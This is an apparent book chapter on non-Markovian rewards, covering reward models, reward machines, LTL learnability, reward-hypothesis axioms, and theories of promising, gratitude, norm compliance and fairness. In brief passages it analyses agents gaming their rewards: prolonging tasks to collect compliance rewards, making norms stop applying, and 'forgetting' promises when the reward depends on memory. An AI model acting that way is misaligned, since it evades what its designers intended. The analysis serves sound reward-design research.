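For many objectives, the only available source of reward is human judgement. A common approach is to show people two examples of behaviour, ask which is better, and train a reward model, which is a neural network that gives each example a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the score. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

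People who see each trajectory from beginning to end can take promises into account when they choose between trajectories. Whether the reward model can do so depends on how it calculates the score. One simple design scores each step from the current state and action alone, then adds up the scores. Suppose people compare trajectories from the two-day example, where the state on day 2 is only "at home", and prefer helping after a promise and resting after silence. Day 1 is the same on both sides of each comparison, so its score cancels out. The model fails for the same reason as the earlier reward on "at home", because it would have to score helping both above and below resting in the same state.

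Training will then produce a compromise. If three in ten comparisons involve a promise, the best fit scores resting about 0.85 higher than helping, whether or not there was a promise, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. An agent that maximises this score will always rest on day 2. The people expressed the right judgement, but the reward model could not represent it. A model that reads the whole trajectory can fit both preferences.

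Reward models for chatbots can avoid this problem because they usually read the conversation so far as well as the new reply. The language model that writes the reply has the conversation too. The state is then the whole history, and each new message extends it. If an assistant agreed in its second message to answer in French, the agreement is still in its state when it writes its twentieth.

This works only within the context window, the text the model can take in at once. Earlier sessions are not part of the state unless the system stores and retrieves them. Suppose an assistant promises on Monday to use a client's new name in all future letters, and the client's colleague opens a new session on Thursday. If the system kept nothing from Monday, the assistant's state is the same as if it had never promised, so it can't learn to tell the two cases apart, whatever the reward.

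A model may not use the history even when it is available. Krug and Neider gave one agent its last 100 states instead of a machine. This should have been enough for the tasks, but the agent did worse than those with a machine. Language models start with far more training in using earlier text than that agent had, so its result is only limited evidence about them.

Raters also need to see the history. Suppose a rater sees only the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reply "Canberra is the capital." The reply is fine unless the assistant had agreed to answer in French. A rater who can't see that agreement has to give the same mark in both cases, and adding more raters with the same view doesn't help. If some raters see the earlier messages and others don't, their marks will differ for a reason the reward model may not be able to detect. The disagreement will then look random,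 much as a history-dependent reward can to Gaon and Brafman's agent.

An assistant might say early in a conversation, "I'll check the figures at the end." A rater who reads that message when it appears can't know whether the assistant will do so. A multi-turn reward model can deal with this by comparing whole conversations. But a single judgement on forty messages gives little indication of which one was at fault. *DeepDFA* has the same problem with a reward that comes only at the end of a task. Raters could mark the message where the assistant should have checked the figures and didn't, but they would then be doing the work of a labelling function by hand.

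## How much memory is needed, and what can memory not fix?

An agent that stores its whole history never sees the same state twice, so it has little to learn from. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that general history-based rewards are a sensible target for learning. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that the number of augmented states can grow like (|S| + |A|)ᴴ, where H is the length of the history. With an office of 108 squares and four actions, that is about 18 billion for H = 5. Many of those sequences are impossible because the agent moves one square at a time, but the number still grows exponentially.

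Most rules need a much smaller record than this. For some, however, even the smallest record is large.

### A bit for every day

Suppose an agent can promise on any morning to phone Ana exactly ten days later, and it earns a reward for each promised call it makes. The record needs one bit for each day of the delay, so ten bits, just as it needs two bits for coffee due exactly two steps after an order.

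No record can use fewer states, because it must distinguish every pattern of promises over the last ten days. For example, if two histories differ in whether the agent promised three days ago, a call seven days from now will earn a reward after one history but not the other, so they need different augmented states. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of promises over ten days, and each needs its own version of every ordinary state. If promises fall due after twenty days, there are more than a million patterns.

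In temporal logic, "f was true k steps ago" is written as f preceded by k copies of ⊖. Each extra ⊖ adds one symbol to the formula and doubles the number of versions of a state. Thiébaux and colleagues use this formula to show that even the smallest equivalent MDP can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

A small change to the rule can remove the need for most of this memory. Suppose a call earns a reward if the agent made a promise at any time in the previous ten days. Then only the latest promise matters. The record needs eleven possible values, one for each number of days since that promise, from one to ten, and one for "longer ago or never". Four bits are enough to store it. For twenty days, five bits are enough.

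### Objectives with different discount factors

Sometimes a single number can replace a long history. Pitis considers an agent that serves several objectives, each with its own discount factor. They might belong to a couple who share a household robot, or to one person who cares about both work and play. In the main example, a day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two totals together:

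| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

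Neither objective depends on the past, yet no Markovian reward can make the agent play exactly once, because it is in the same state every day. Pitis proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes the standard axioms of rational choice, that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good on every objective, and that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. Under these assumptions, a Markovian reward can combine arbitrary objectives only if they have the same discount factor. The axioms require the combined value to be a weighted sum with fixed weights. But each day of discounting multiplies the value of future play by 0.5 and the value of future work by 0.9, so following the original plan after one day would require different weights.

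The agent can solve this by storing a weight for each objective and updating it at every step. Suppose the agent's overall discount factor is 0.9. The weight on work then stays at 1, while the weight on play falls to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after one day. On the second day, play is worth 0.56 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 for work, so the agent starts work as planned. The weight on play takes a new value every day, so a table of states would still grow without limit. But after ten days the weight is below 0.003, and the agent loses almost nothing by rounding it to zero.

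With this record, the agent's first-day preferences govern every later day, and Pitis doubts that they should. In a variant of the example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With the full record, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its first-day preferences. Pitis suggests letting the record fade in favour of current preferences. If the record keeps 90% of its influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105 by its first-day preferences, only slightly less than with the full record.

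### Counting favours

The rule "Return as many favours as you have received" requires unlimited counting, like the earlier rule about promised favours, so an agent with a finite record can't follow it in every case. If the record has a limited number of values, at least two different numbers of favours received, say three and seven, must leave it with the same value. After the agent returns three favours, its record is the same whether it has repaid everything or still owes four.

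The rule still doesn't need much memory in practice. Ten bits are enough to count to 1,000, and the promise to phone in ten days also needs ten. An agent that will never owe more than 1,000 favours could use an ordinary reward machine, but the machine would need a separate state for every possible number of favours owed.

*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) avoids this by adding counters to the machine. Its example is a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a certain state. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) instead add a stack, a pile of symbols from which the machine can read and remove only the top one. To track favours, the machine adds a token when the agent receives a favour and removes a token when the agent returns one. A stack also preserves order, so the machine can reward an agent for finding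 treasure in a maze and then retracing its steps to the exit.

A stack can express more rules than one counter but fewer than two counters, which can express any rule that a computer program can check. Suppose Ana and Ben have both done the agent favours, and it has to return the right number to each of them in any order. Two counters can keep track of this, but one stack can't, because the tokens that record Ana's favours may be underneath Ben's. A stack would work only if the agent always repaid the most recent favour first.

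A stack can also take up a lot of space. With one kind of token, there are only n + 1 possible stacks of up to n tokens, but a stack that records ten steps in a maze with four directions could contain any of more than a million paths.

The agent often doesn't need to see the whole stack. In the maze, the top symbol shows which way to step back. With favours, it shows whether the agent still owes anything. Varricchione and colleagues therefore keep the whole stack in the machine but let the agent's policy depend on only the top k symbols. The agent loses nothing if the symbols further down don't change which action is best. So scoring an agent's behaviour can require much more memory than choosing the right action.

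One of their experiments resembles the rule about favours. An agent on a grid has to keep visiting square A, and after each visit A has an even chance of turning into B. Once the agent has seen B, it must visit C as many times as it visited A. An agent that saw only the top of the stack learned to do this, but one that saw the whole stack had not caught up by the end of training. An agent with a counting automaton also learned the task when it reused each experience for other counter values, though its results varied more.

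The difference was clearer in the 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes. The agent that saw the top symbol learned to solve all three, while the agent that saw the whole stack solved only the smallest. The counting automaton had to store the path as a single number in base four, which took exponentially many operations to maintain. One version of the agent using this automaton solved the smallest maze. The version that reused experience solved none, because it had exponentially many counter values to update.

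In another test, an agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then reproduce their pattern of odd and even numbers in reverse. On the larger of two maps, an agent with a stack learned to do this consistently, while an agent with a recurrent network did not improve.

### Promises without a deadline

Some goals need almost no memory but are still hard to learn. Suppose a robot has promised to return Ana's book eventually. One bit records whether it has done so. The robot can send the book with either of two couriers. On each attempt, the good courier delivers the book with probability p, while the bad courier loses it forever with probability p. Otherwise, either courier brings it back. The robot doesn't know which courier is which, but it can practise with other books first.

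The book will arrive with probability 1 if the robot keeps using the good courier, and is certain to be lost if it keeps using the bad one. But if p is tiny, the robot may practise for a year, see both couriers bring back every book, and still have to guess which courier is the good one.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use two environments with this structure in their proof. For an agent to find a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ in both, the number of practice attempts must be at least

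log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because the robot doesn't know p, it can't choose in advance a number of attempts that will be enough.

Their theorem covers every formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) for sequences that never end. A standard guarantee is that the agent's policy will very probably be close to the best after a number of samples that depends on the size of the environment but not on its probabilities. The theorem shows that this guarantee is possible if and only if the formula can always be judged true or false within a fixed number of steps. Neither "eventually return the book" nor "never reveal the secret" meets this condition.

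A deadline, as in "Return the book within 100 attempts", makes a guarantee possible. If p is one in a million, even the good courier has only about a 0.01% chance of delivering the book in that time, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. A guarantee is also possible without a deadline if the designer knows a minimum value for p. When Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms, the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

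Discounting has a similar effect to a deadline, because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, but it changes the goal. Suppose one courier has an even chance of delivering the book now and will otherwise lose it, while another is certain to deliver it in ten days. A robot that has promised only to return the book eventually should choose the certain delivery. With γ = 0.9, however, that delivery is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and the gamble is worth 0.5, so the robot gambles. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects this choice by making the certain delivery worth 0.90. But if that delivery took 100 days, it would be worth only 0.37, and the robot would gamble again.

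Many learning methods for LTL have adjustable settings that play a similar role. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) observes that the best policies under these methods match the original goal only in a limit that the settings can never reach.

Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run. This gives the distant future its full weight, but then no single event matters. A penalty of 5 for breaking a promise lowers the average by 0.000005 over a million steps, and by nothing over an unlimited run. Yang and colleagues add that learning algorithms have no guarantees for average reward either, without further assumptions about the environment.

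### Turning a ranking of histories into a reward

Suppose that the agent remembers everything and has no trouble learning. If each run ends after a fixed number of steps, a designer can turn any complete ranking of histories, however strange, into a reward. In the two-day example, someone might rank resting after silence first, then helping after silence, helping after a promise and, last, resting after a promise. The designer can give these histories rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively, at the end of the second day. If γ is less than 1, the designer divides each reward by the discount that will apply to it.

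With chance involved, the order alone isn't enough. It doesn't settle whether a certain 3 is better than an even chance of 4 or 1. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, therefore start from preferences between lotteries over histories. They use the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
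- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a number u(h) for each history h such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. The designer can pay u(h) at the end or in instalments. If the history so far is h and the next step is t, the instalment is

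u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Without discounting, the instalments add up to the value of the final history minus a constant. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing the instalments generally requires remembering the complete history, which a limited agent may not be able to do.

A Markovian reward requires a fifth axiom. Roughly, under this axiom, adding the same event to the beginning of two histories may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. The two-day example violates this, because a promise on day 1 reverses the ranking of helping and resting on day 2. Including the promise in the state removes the conflict.

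The first axiom is also open to question. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that virtues such as justice and mercy are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. Even if someone can't rank keeping a promise against helping a stranger, a reward implies either that one is better or that they are equally good.

These conditions help explain two kinds of counterexample from Abel and colleagues. One is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Suppose a reward made both "always left" and "always right" optimal. Left and right would then be equally good in every square that both policies visit, so a policy that mixed them would be optimal too. Memory solves this problem because the agent can record its first move and earn a reward for each later move that matches it. Bowling and colleagues find that a similar example, in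 which the agent must take opposite actions in two states, violates the fifth axiom.

In the other kind, two policies differ only in what they do in a state that the agent never reaches. For example, two agents might both keep their promises, though one would break them for a bribe that nobody will ever offer. Both agents produce the same histories, so no reward can favour the incorruptible one, however much of the history it depends on. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. People don't always accept that assumption, and might well think less of a friend who would have taken the bribe.

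### Goals that depend on many runs

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies three further groups of tasks that Markovian rewards mostly can't express. The paper keeps the original states and requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a real agent rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to guide it among the others. Adding the history to the state solves some of these problems but not all.

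The first group involves risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble's average is higher. Economists often model this by applying a function such as the square root to the total, because √5 ≈ 2.24 is more than half of √11, or about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can transform the total in this way across all conceivable sequences of states and actions. The only possible changes are multiplying the total by a positive number and adding a constant.

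Memory removes this limit. An agent that records its total reward so far can receive, at each step, the increase in the square root of that total. The first unit of reward is then worth 1, while the fifth is worth √5 − √4 ≈ 0.24. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, and storing the whole history in the state gives any environment this shape.

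The same method doesn't work for every attitude to risk. Suppose a designer scores policies by their average total minus twice the variance, which measures how much the total varies between runs. A policy that always earns 0 scores 0, and one that always earns 2 scores 2. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −1, which is worse than either. No reward on histories can reproduce this ranking, because the expected reward from a coin toss always lies between those of the two options.

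Memory may still be enough to make the best policy optimal. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large penalty for variance in the total, it should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends on the first number can produce this behaviour, even though no reward can rank every mixture of policies correctly.

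Tasks with several objectives raise the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate show that a Markovian reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum. Suppose an agent has promised both Ana and Ben that it will help them on Saturday, but has time for only one. A designer wants to maximise the smaller of their two expected rewards. Always helping Ana scores 0, because Ben gets nothing, and always helping Ben scores 0 too. Tossing a coin gives each of them 0.5, so it scores 0.5. Again, no reward on histories can rank the coin toss above both alternatives. (If the toss itself is part of the history, the designer could pay the agent for tossing the coin, but that would be a reward for following a procedure.)

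If there are two Saturdays and the designer cares about the smaller total in each run, memory is enough. The agent records whom it helped on the first Saturday and helps the other person on the second.

Limits on averages are another example. Suppose keeping a promise earns 1, breaking it earns 3, and the designer allows the agent to break at most one promise in ten on average. Always breaking promises is not allowed, so it ranks below always keeping them. But breaking one in ten is allowed and earns 1.2 on average, so it ranks above always keeping them. This violates independence, because mixing in a little of a worse policy has produced a better one. A penalty of exactly 2 for each broken promise would make the agent indifferent between keeping and breaking promises, so nothing would stop it from breaking every one.

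A designer might instead want promises to take absolute priority, with other rewards used only to break ties. This is another ranking of histories when outcomes are certain, but it violates continuity when they depend on chance. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 1,000, the agent will still accept a 0.2% risk of breaking one for a reward of 3, because the expected penalty is 2. A larger penalty reduces the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero.

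The distinction between one run and many also matters when the goal is to explore. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to visit both. If the goal is to visit all states equally often on average over many runs, the agent can toss a coin each time it is in the middle, and memory gives it no advantage. But in half of the runs it will visit the same room twice. To explore evenly in each run, it has to remember which room it has visited. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for this second goal is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

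### What the agent could have done

The last group of tasks that Skalse and Abate discuss depends on what is possible. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does.

Promises can have this form too. Suppose an agent promises to be on call all weekend, stays at home, and never gets a call. If the road was open, the agent kept its promise, but if a flood had closed the road on Friday night without the agent knowing, it could not have come. The agent's history may be the same in both cases. More memory wouldn't help, because the cases differ in what would have happened if someone had phoned.

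A designer who knows the environment can deal with this by marking the states from which the agent could reach the friend. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for any single known environment. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in every environment. They regard this as a serious limitation, because reinforcement learning is usually meant to let an agent work in environments the designer doesn't fully understand. Specialised algorithms can still handle some of these tasks, and many that involve risk or several objectives, but they maximise something other than an ordinary reward.

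## What must the state record about a promise or a favour?

The formula for an outstanding promise depends on three events, "promised", "helped" and "released". Each one is a moral judgement, though the logic represents it as a plain fact. Somebody has to decide whether the agent's words were a promise, whether what it did counts as helping, and whether the person who released the agent had the right to do so.

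A larger machine for a single promise shows where these judgements are needed. Its first four states are "none", "outstanding", "kept" and "released". In "remedy owed", the agent has failed to do what it promised and still has to do something about it. In "broken", the agent has failed and doesn't have to do anything more.

| Move | Event | What the labelling function must decide first |
|---|---|---|
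| none → outstanding | promise made | Were the words a promise? Did the agent give them freely? Did the other person accept? |
| outstanding → kept | performed | Does what the agent did count as what it promised? |
| outstanding → released | released | Who may let the agent off, and did they do so freely? |
| outstanding → none | lapsed | Has the promise lost its purpose? |
| outstanding → remedy owed | breached | Did the agent have an excuse? |
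| remedy owed → broken | remedied | Was the apology or repair enough? |

The six states fit in three bits, and almost all the difficulty is in the right-hand column. Fewer states may be enough, because nothing more is due in "kept", "released" or "broken". These three can merge unless a later reward depends on the difference. For example, a designer who wants the agent to thank a friend for releasing it from a promise has to keep "released" separate.

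### When words become a promise

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, and their theories require the labelling function to look for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) distinguishes four main kinds of theory:

- On normative power theories, people can bind themselves simply by promising. David Owens thinks that people often want authority over what others do, and that promising exists to give it to them. If someone promises Ana a lift home, she gains the right to require it.
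- On convention theories, a promise is a move in a social practice, as a home run is a move in baseball. John Rawls held that someone who benefits from a just practice of promising and then breaks a promise is free-riding on the practice.
- On expectation theories, the promisor leads the promisee, the person who receives the promise, to expect something. T. M. Scanlon thinks that breaking the promise is wrong for much the same reason as deceiving the promisee.
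- On Margaret Gilbert's theory, a promise is a joint commitment, which begins once both people have openly expressed their readiness to make it.

Suppose a friend who has broken a dozen promises tells Ana, "I promise to help you move on Saturday." Ana says "fine", but doesn't believe it and hires movers. On Scanlon's principle, a promisor must have good reason to think the promise has given the other person assurance. This friend has no such reason, so the machine apparently stays in "none". On Owens's theory, Ana has accepted the promise and now has authority over the friend's Saturday, so the machine moves to "outstanding". It also moves there on Rawls's theory, as long as the friend spoke freely and the practice is just. Scanlon discusses a similar case, the "profligate pal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expectation theorists must either deny that the pal has an obligation,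 which seems very counterintuitive, or find another source for it.

A similar problem arises if someone makes a promise to a companion on a desert island and the companion then dies, because nobody is left to expect the promise to be kept. James Stacey Taylor argues that Owens's theory also has trouble here, since the dead can't exercise authority over anyone. Rawls's rule fits the case more easily because it depends only on whether the promisor said the words in the right circumstances. Nick Leonard argues that promises to small children cause trouble for other theories, because a child may be unable to rely on a promise, as expectation theories require, or to form the complex intentions that joint commitment requires.

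Critics also argue that expectation theories are circular. Ana's obvious reason for expecting help is that the agent now has an obligation to help her, but on these theories it has no obligation until she expects help. A labelling function that records a promise only when there is a well-founded expectation might therefore never record one. Abraham Roth replies that accepting a promise means intending that the promisor will act, and that people don't normally need evidence for the beliefs that come with their intentions.

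The timing of acceptance can matter too. If an agent leaves a promise on Ana's voicemail on Tuesday and she hears it on Thursday, a machine that requires acceptance can't record the promise until Thursday. Hallie Liberto argues that acceptance must be able to come after the obligation has begun. If Liberto is right, the machine would need another state for promises that Ana hasn't yet heard.

### Keeping, cancelling and excusing

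The words of a promise, even a clear one, don't settle what counts as keeping it. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, argue that a promisor communicates, often implicitly, a reason to do the promised thing for the promisee's sake, which they call the point of the promise. Alice tells Brandon that she will be at the pub at eight, and the point is to have a drink together. If she arrives at 8.00 and leaves at 8.01, she has done what she said but still wronged him. Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that Joel can find her in a crowd. If she tells him in time, she can wear an equally visible yellow coat instead.

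A promise can also lose its point. Leo promised Karen a model ship for her collection, but she has since sold the collection and wants the ship for firewood. On Riedener and Schwind's account, Leo no longer has to give it to her, although she hasn't released him. If a violinist promised a neighbour not to play on Sundays, the obligation weakens as the neighbour goes deaf. So the record has to include the reason for the promise as well as its wording, and the labelling function has to keep checking whether the reason still holds.

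Normally only the promisee can release the promisor. This makes promises to oneself puzzling because, as Thomas Hobbes pointed out, someone who can release themselves at any time doesn't seem bound at all. Some philosophers accept that people can release themselves and try to resolve the difficulty, while Alida Liberman argues that some commitments to oneself, such as vows, are irrevocable. A designer whose robot makes resolutions has to decide whether the machine includes a "released" move for them.

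Whether an excuse holds depends on what caused the failure. If the car won't start on Saturday, it matters whether the battery failed by itself or the agent left the lights on all night. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) deals with agents that avoid a norm by making it stop applying. It adds a function that returns −1 when the agent is responsible for the norm no longer applying and 0 otherwise. A record of the dead battery alone would not be enough to compute that value.

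Someone with a good excuse for missing a deadline may still have to do what they promised. In another of Riedener and Schwind's examples, Norah promises to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but Helen takes it on a trip and brings it back on Sunday. Norah has done nothing wrong, yet she should hand the book over on Sunday. The six-state machine can't represent this properly, because even if it moved to "remedy owed" without a penalty, it would move to "broken" once Norah returned the book. It needs a seventh state for promises that are late through no fault of the promisor.

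### What remains after a breach

What an agent should do after breaking a promise depends on why it made the promise. Riedener and Schwind compare two cases. Nathan promised his children that he would give up smoking, and then smoked a few cigarettes at a party. The promise was for the sake of his health, which still gives him a reason not to smoke, so he should apologise and stay off cigarettes. Melody promised to be faithful to Lynn, and then had a long affair that ruined the relationship. She should apologise and perhaps make amends, but she doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate, because the trust that her promise was meant to protect is gone. The legal philosopher John Gardner called the general idea the continuity thesis. It holds that a secondary obligation, which arises when the original one is broken, serves the reasons for the original as far as it still can.

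The theories of promising also differ over who is wronged when a promise is broken. Scanlon objected that if breaking a promise is wrong because it damages the practice of promising, it wrongs everyone who relies on the practice, whereas the main complaint surely belongs to the promisee. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace combine the two views, using the practice to explain the obligation and the betrayed expectation to explain why the breach wrongs the promisee in particular. A remedy state has to record who was wronged, and most people would say that was Ana, not the general public.

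Logicians call a duty that arises from violating another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to order more. Such duties are hard to express as simple rewards. The method in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) punishes an agent that has failed in its first duty equally whether or not it does the second-best thing, such as apologising for a broken promise.

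Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, introduced a method that attaches a separate penalty to each kind of violation. As Brafman and colleagues did with rewards, they write each violation as an LTLf formula, which a program turns into an automaton. They penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm doesn't apply, so it might prolong a task just to collect the rewards.

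In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the same researchers (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) later found a way to calculate the penalties. Their simulated merchant must stay out of dangerous areas but, if bandits attack it in one, must give up its goods instead of fighting. The lowest penalties that made the merchant obey were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to give up the goods. The merchant then surrendered its goods in the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and went around the next. The penalties depend on how much reward the merchant loses by obeying, so they don't mean that the second violation is 23 times as bad.

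A harder test used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase it. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gave its agents three norms: never eat a ghost, eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and give up a turn after eating one. The first two conflict, so the agent has to break one of them. The table gives averages per game for the learning algorithm PPO.

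| | Trained without norms | Trained with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to eat a ghost in time | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Failures to give up a turn | 3.39 | 0.003 |
| Games won | 85% | 90% |
| Score | 1,498 | 1,030 |

So the agent usually ate the one ghost it had to eat, made up for it immediately, and left the others alone. A second algorithm, DQN, never failed to give up its turn but missed the deadline for eating a ghost in 12% of games.

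These tests require very little memory of wrongdoing. The merchant can see that it is in danger and under attack, and Pac-Man has to make up for its violation at once. After a violation, the automaton returns to an earlier state so that it can detect the next one. An apology that is due within a week needs a state that lasts, which the designer could define as

remedy owed = (¬remedied ∧ ¬forgiven) S breached

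Neufeld and colleagues' method allows duties with a trigger and a deadline, so it could probably handle this formula's equivalent in LTLf. But "remedied" requires a judgement about whether an apology was good enough, whereas "give up a turn" is a fixed action that a program can easily detect.

### Why gratitude is harder to record

A machine for gratitude might have three states: "none", "thanks due" and "debt discharged". Emily's drive to the hospital would move it to the second state, and giving her a bunch of flowers would move it to the third.

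Telech (2026), in *Gratitude's Fitting Growth*, follows most of the philosophical literature in treating gratitude as a response to someone's good will. If Emily had been driving to the hospital anyway and hadn't noticed her passenger, the passenger would have benefited just as much but would have no reason to be grateful to her. Even for the first move, the labelling function therefore has to depend on why she drove as well as on the drive itself. A favour also doesn't always have to succeed to merit gratitude. Telech is grateful to a young niece for making breakfast even if the result is inedible.

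A promise usually specifies what the promisor must do, but a favour doesn't specify a return. Gratitude typically includes appreciating the favour and wanting to give thanks, which people can do with flowers, a letter or a hug. If the reward function lists only flowers, it will score a heartfelt letter as ingratitude. A simple count of favours is too permissive, because it would let the agent return a lift to the hospital with any favour, even a grudging one. Emily can't straightforwardly cancel the reason for gratitude. If she says "don't mention it", she may be telling the person she helped not to bother with flowers, but that person can still be grateful.

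The third state is the most doubtful. In Telech's main example, eleven-year-old Tim receives a flute from his aunt Ida, hugs her and thanks her. He ignores the flute for years, takes it up at seventeen, and by his mid-thirties is a world-famous flautist who thinks of music as his calling. He is now far more grateful to Ida than he was as a child, and dedicates his first album to her. Her good will hasn't changed, and Tim knows that. A machine that had moved to "debt discharged" after the hug would not account for the gratitude he expresses in the dedication.

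Telech argues that Tim's increased gratitude is fitting, meaning that it accurately reflects what his aunt Ida did for him. It is fitting partly because the flute caused his success, but also because Ida's gift expressed hopes as well as intentions, and Tim's later life is the kind of thing she could have hoped for. If he had sold the flute to a collector for a fortune, he might be delighted, but on this account he would probably not owe her more gratitude than before. So the state must record the benefactor's good will, the hopes that came with it, and how things turned out, perhaps decades later.

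A designer could add a transition from "debt discharged" back to "thanks due" for good outcomes of this kind. But then the first thanks didn't discharge a debt, so the state is misnamed. Telech's argument is about how grateful it is fitting to feel, and it doesn't show that Tim had a duty to dedicate the album. But if the reward is meant to track gratitude and not just good manners, it must also depend on what happens after the first thank-you.

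### Promises that the agent forgets

All these machines record what happened, but an agent can act only on what it can find out or remember. Suppose a robot promises Ana on Monday to help her on Saturday, and a fault erases its memory on Tuesday. The promise still holds. If the robot doesn't help and Ana complains on Sunday, its memory loss may be an excuse, but it did make the promise.

Many philosophers would say that the robot acted rationally on Saturday. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) discusses time-slice rationality, the view that every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns an agent's state at a single time. The main argument for it is that being rational means doing what makes sense from one's present perspective, and what a person did last week is part of that perspective only if some trace of it remains. "Follow through on the plans you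 made yesterday" is therefore not a fundamental requirement, though "follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday" could be. The first rule is like the advice to buy the winning lottery ticket, which is correct but doesn't help someone who doesn't know which ticket will win.

The objection to this view is that some sequences of choices look irrational even though each choice seems fine at the time. Someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back, and ends up with the same banana and ten cents less. In Doody's example, a game-show contestant puts a $50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday, changes their mind moments later, and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. This seems foolish, but much less so if the contestant put the voucher in the box that had a five-in-six chance of containing the better holiday and was unlucky.

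Doody tries to explain the difference without any rule that links different times, by appealing to people's desire to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. The first contestant could have hidden the change of mind by taking the beach holiday but didn't, while the second had no way to hide the bad luck. The desire for a good story is a present desire, so acting against it is a failure at a single time. Doody leaves open whether time-slice rationality is true.

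Even if the robot was rational, Ana may still have a complaint, because a defender of the view can say that it also broke its promise. The rule about believed promises also gives an odd result when the robot remembers a promise it never made. If the fault had given it a false memory of promising to help Ben, it would have the same reason to help him as if it had promised, but Ben could not complain if it stayed at home.

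The agent's evidence is distinct from both the facts and its beliefs. Riedener and Schwind think that evidence is usually what matters most for deciding what to do and whom to blame, though they apply this to the point of a promise. For a forgotten promise, it would matter whether a message to Ana was still in the robot's outbox. A robot that never checked its outbox would have a weaker excuse than one with no trace of the promise.

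A designer therefore needs to distinguish the record of what the agent promised from the agent's memory of it. The reward function can depend on the promise itself, while the policy can depend only on the agent's memory and whatever evidence the agent can consult. If the reward, like the policy, depends on the agent's memory, forgetting a promise has the same effect as being released from it, which gives the agent a reason to forget.

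### Remembering who got what

Fairness is another moral concern that often depends on the past, and researchers have tested several kinds of memory for it. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) begin *Remembering to Be Fair* with an example in which two countries share 80,000 vaccine doses. Giving each country 10,000 doses a month for four months seems fairer than fully supplying one country first, although each ends up with 40,000 either way. The researchers describe each person's situation with a function of the whole history, such as the number of doughnuts that person has received so far, and augment the state to make this function Markovian.

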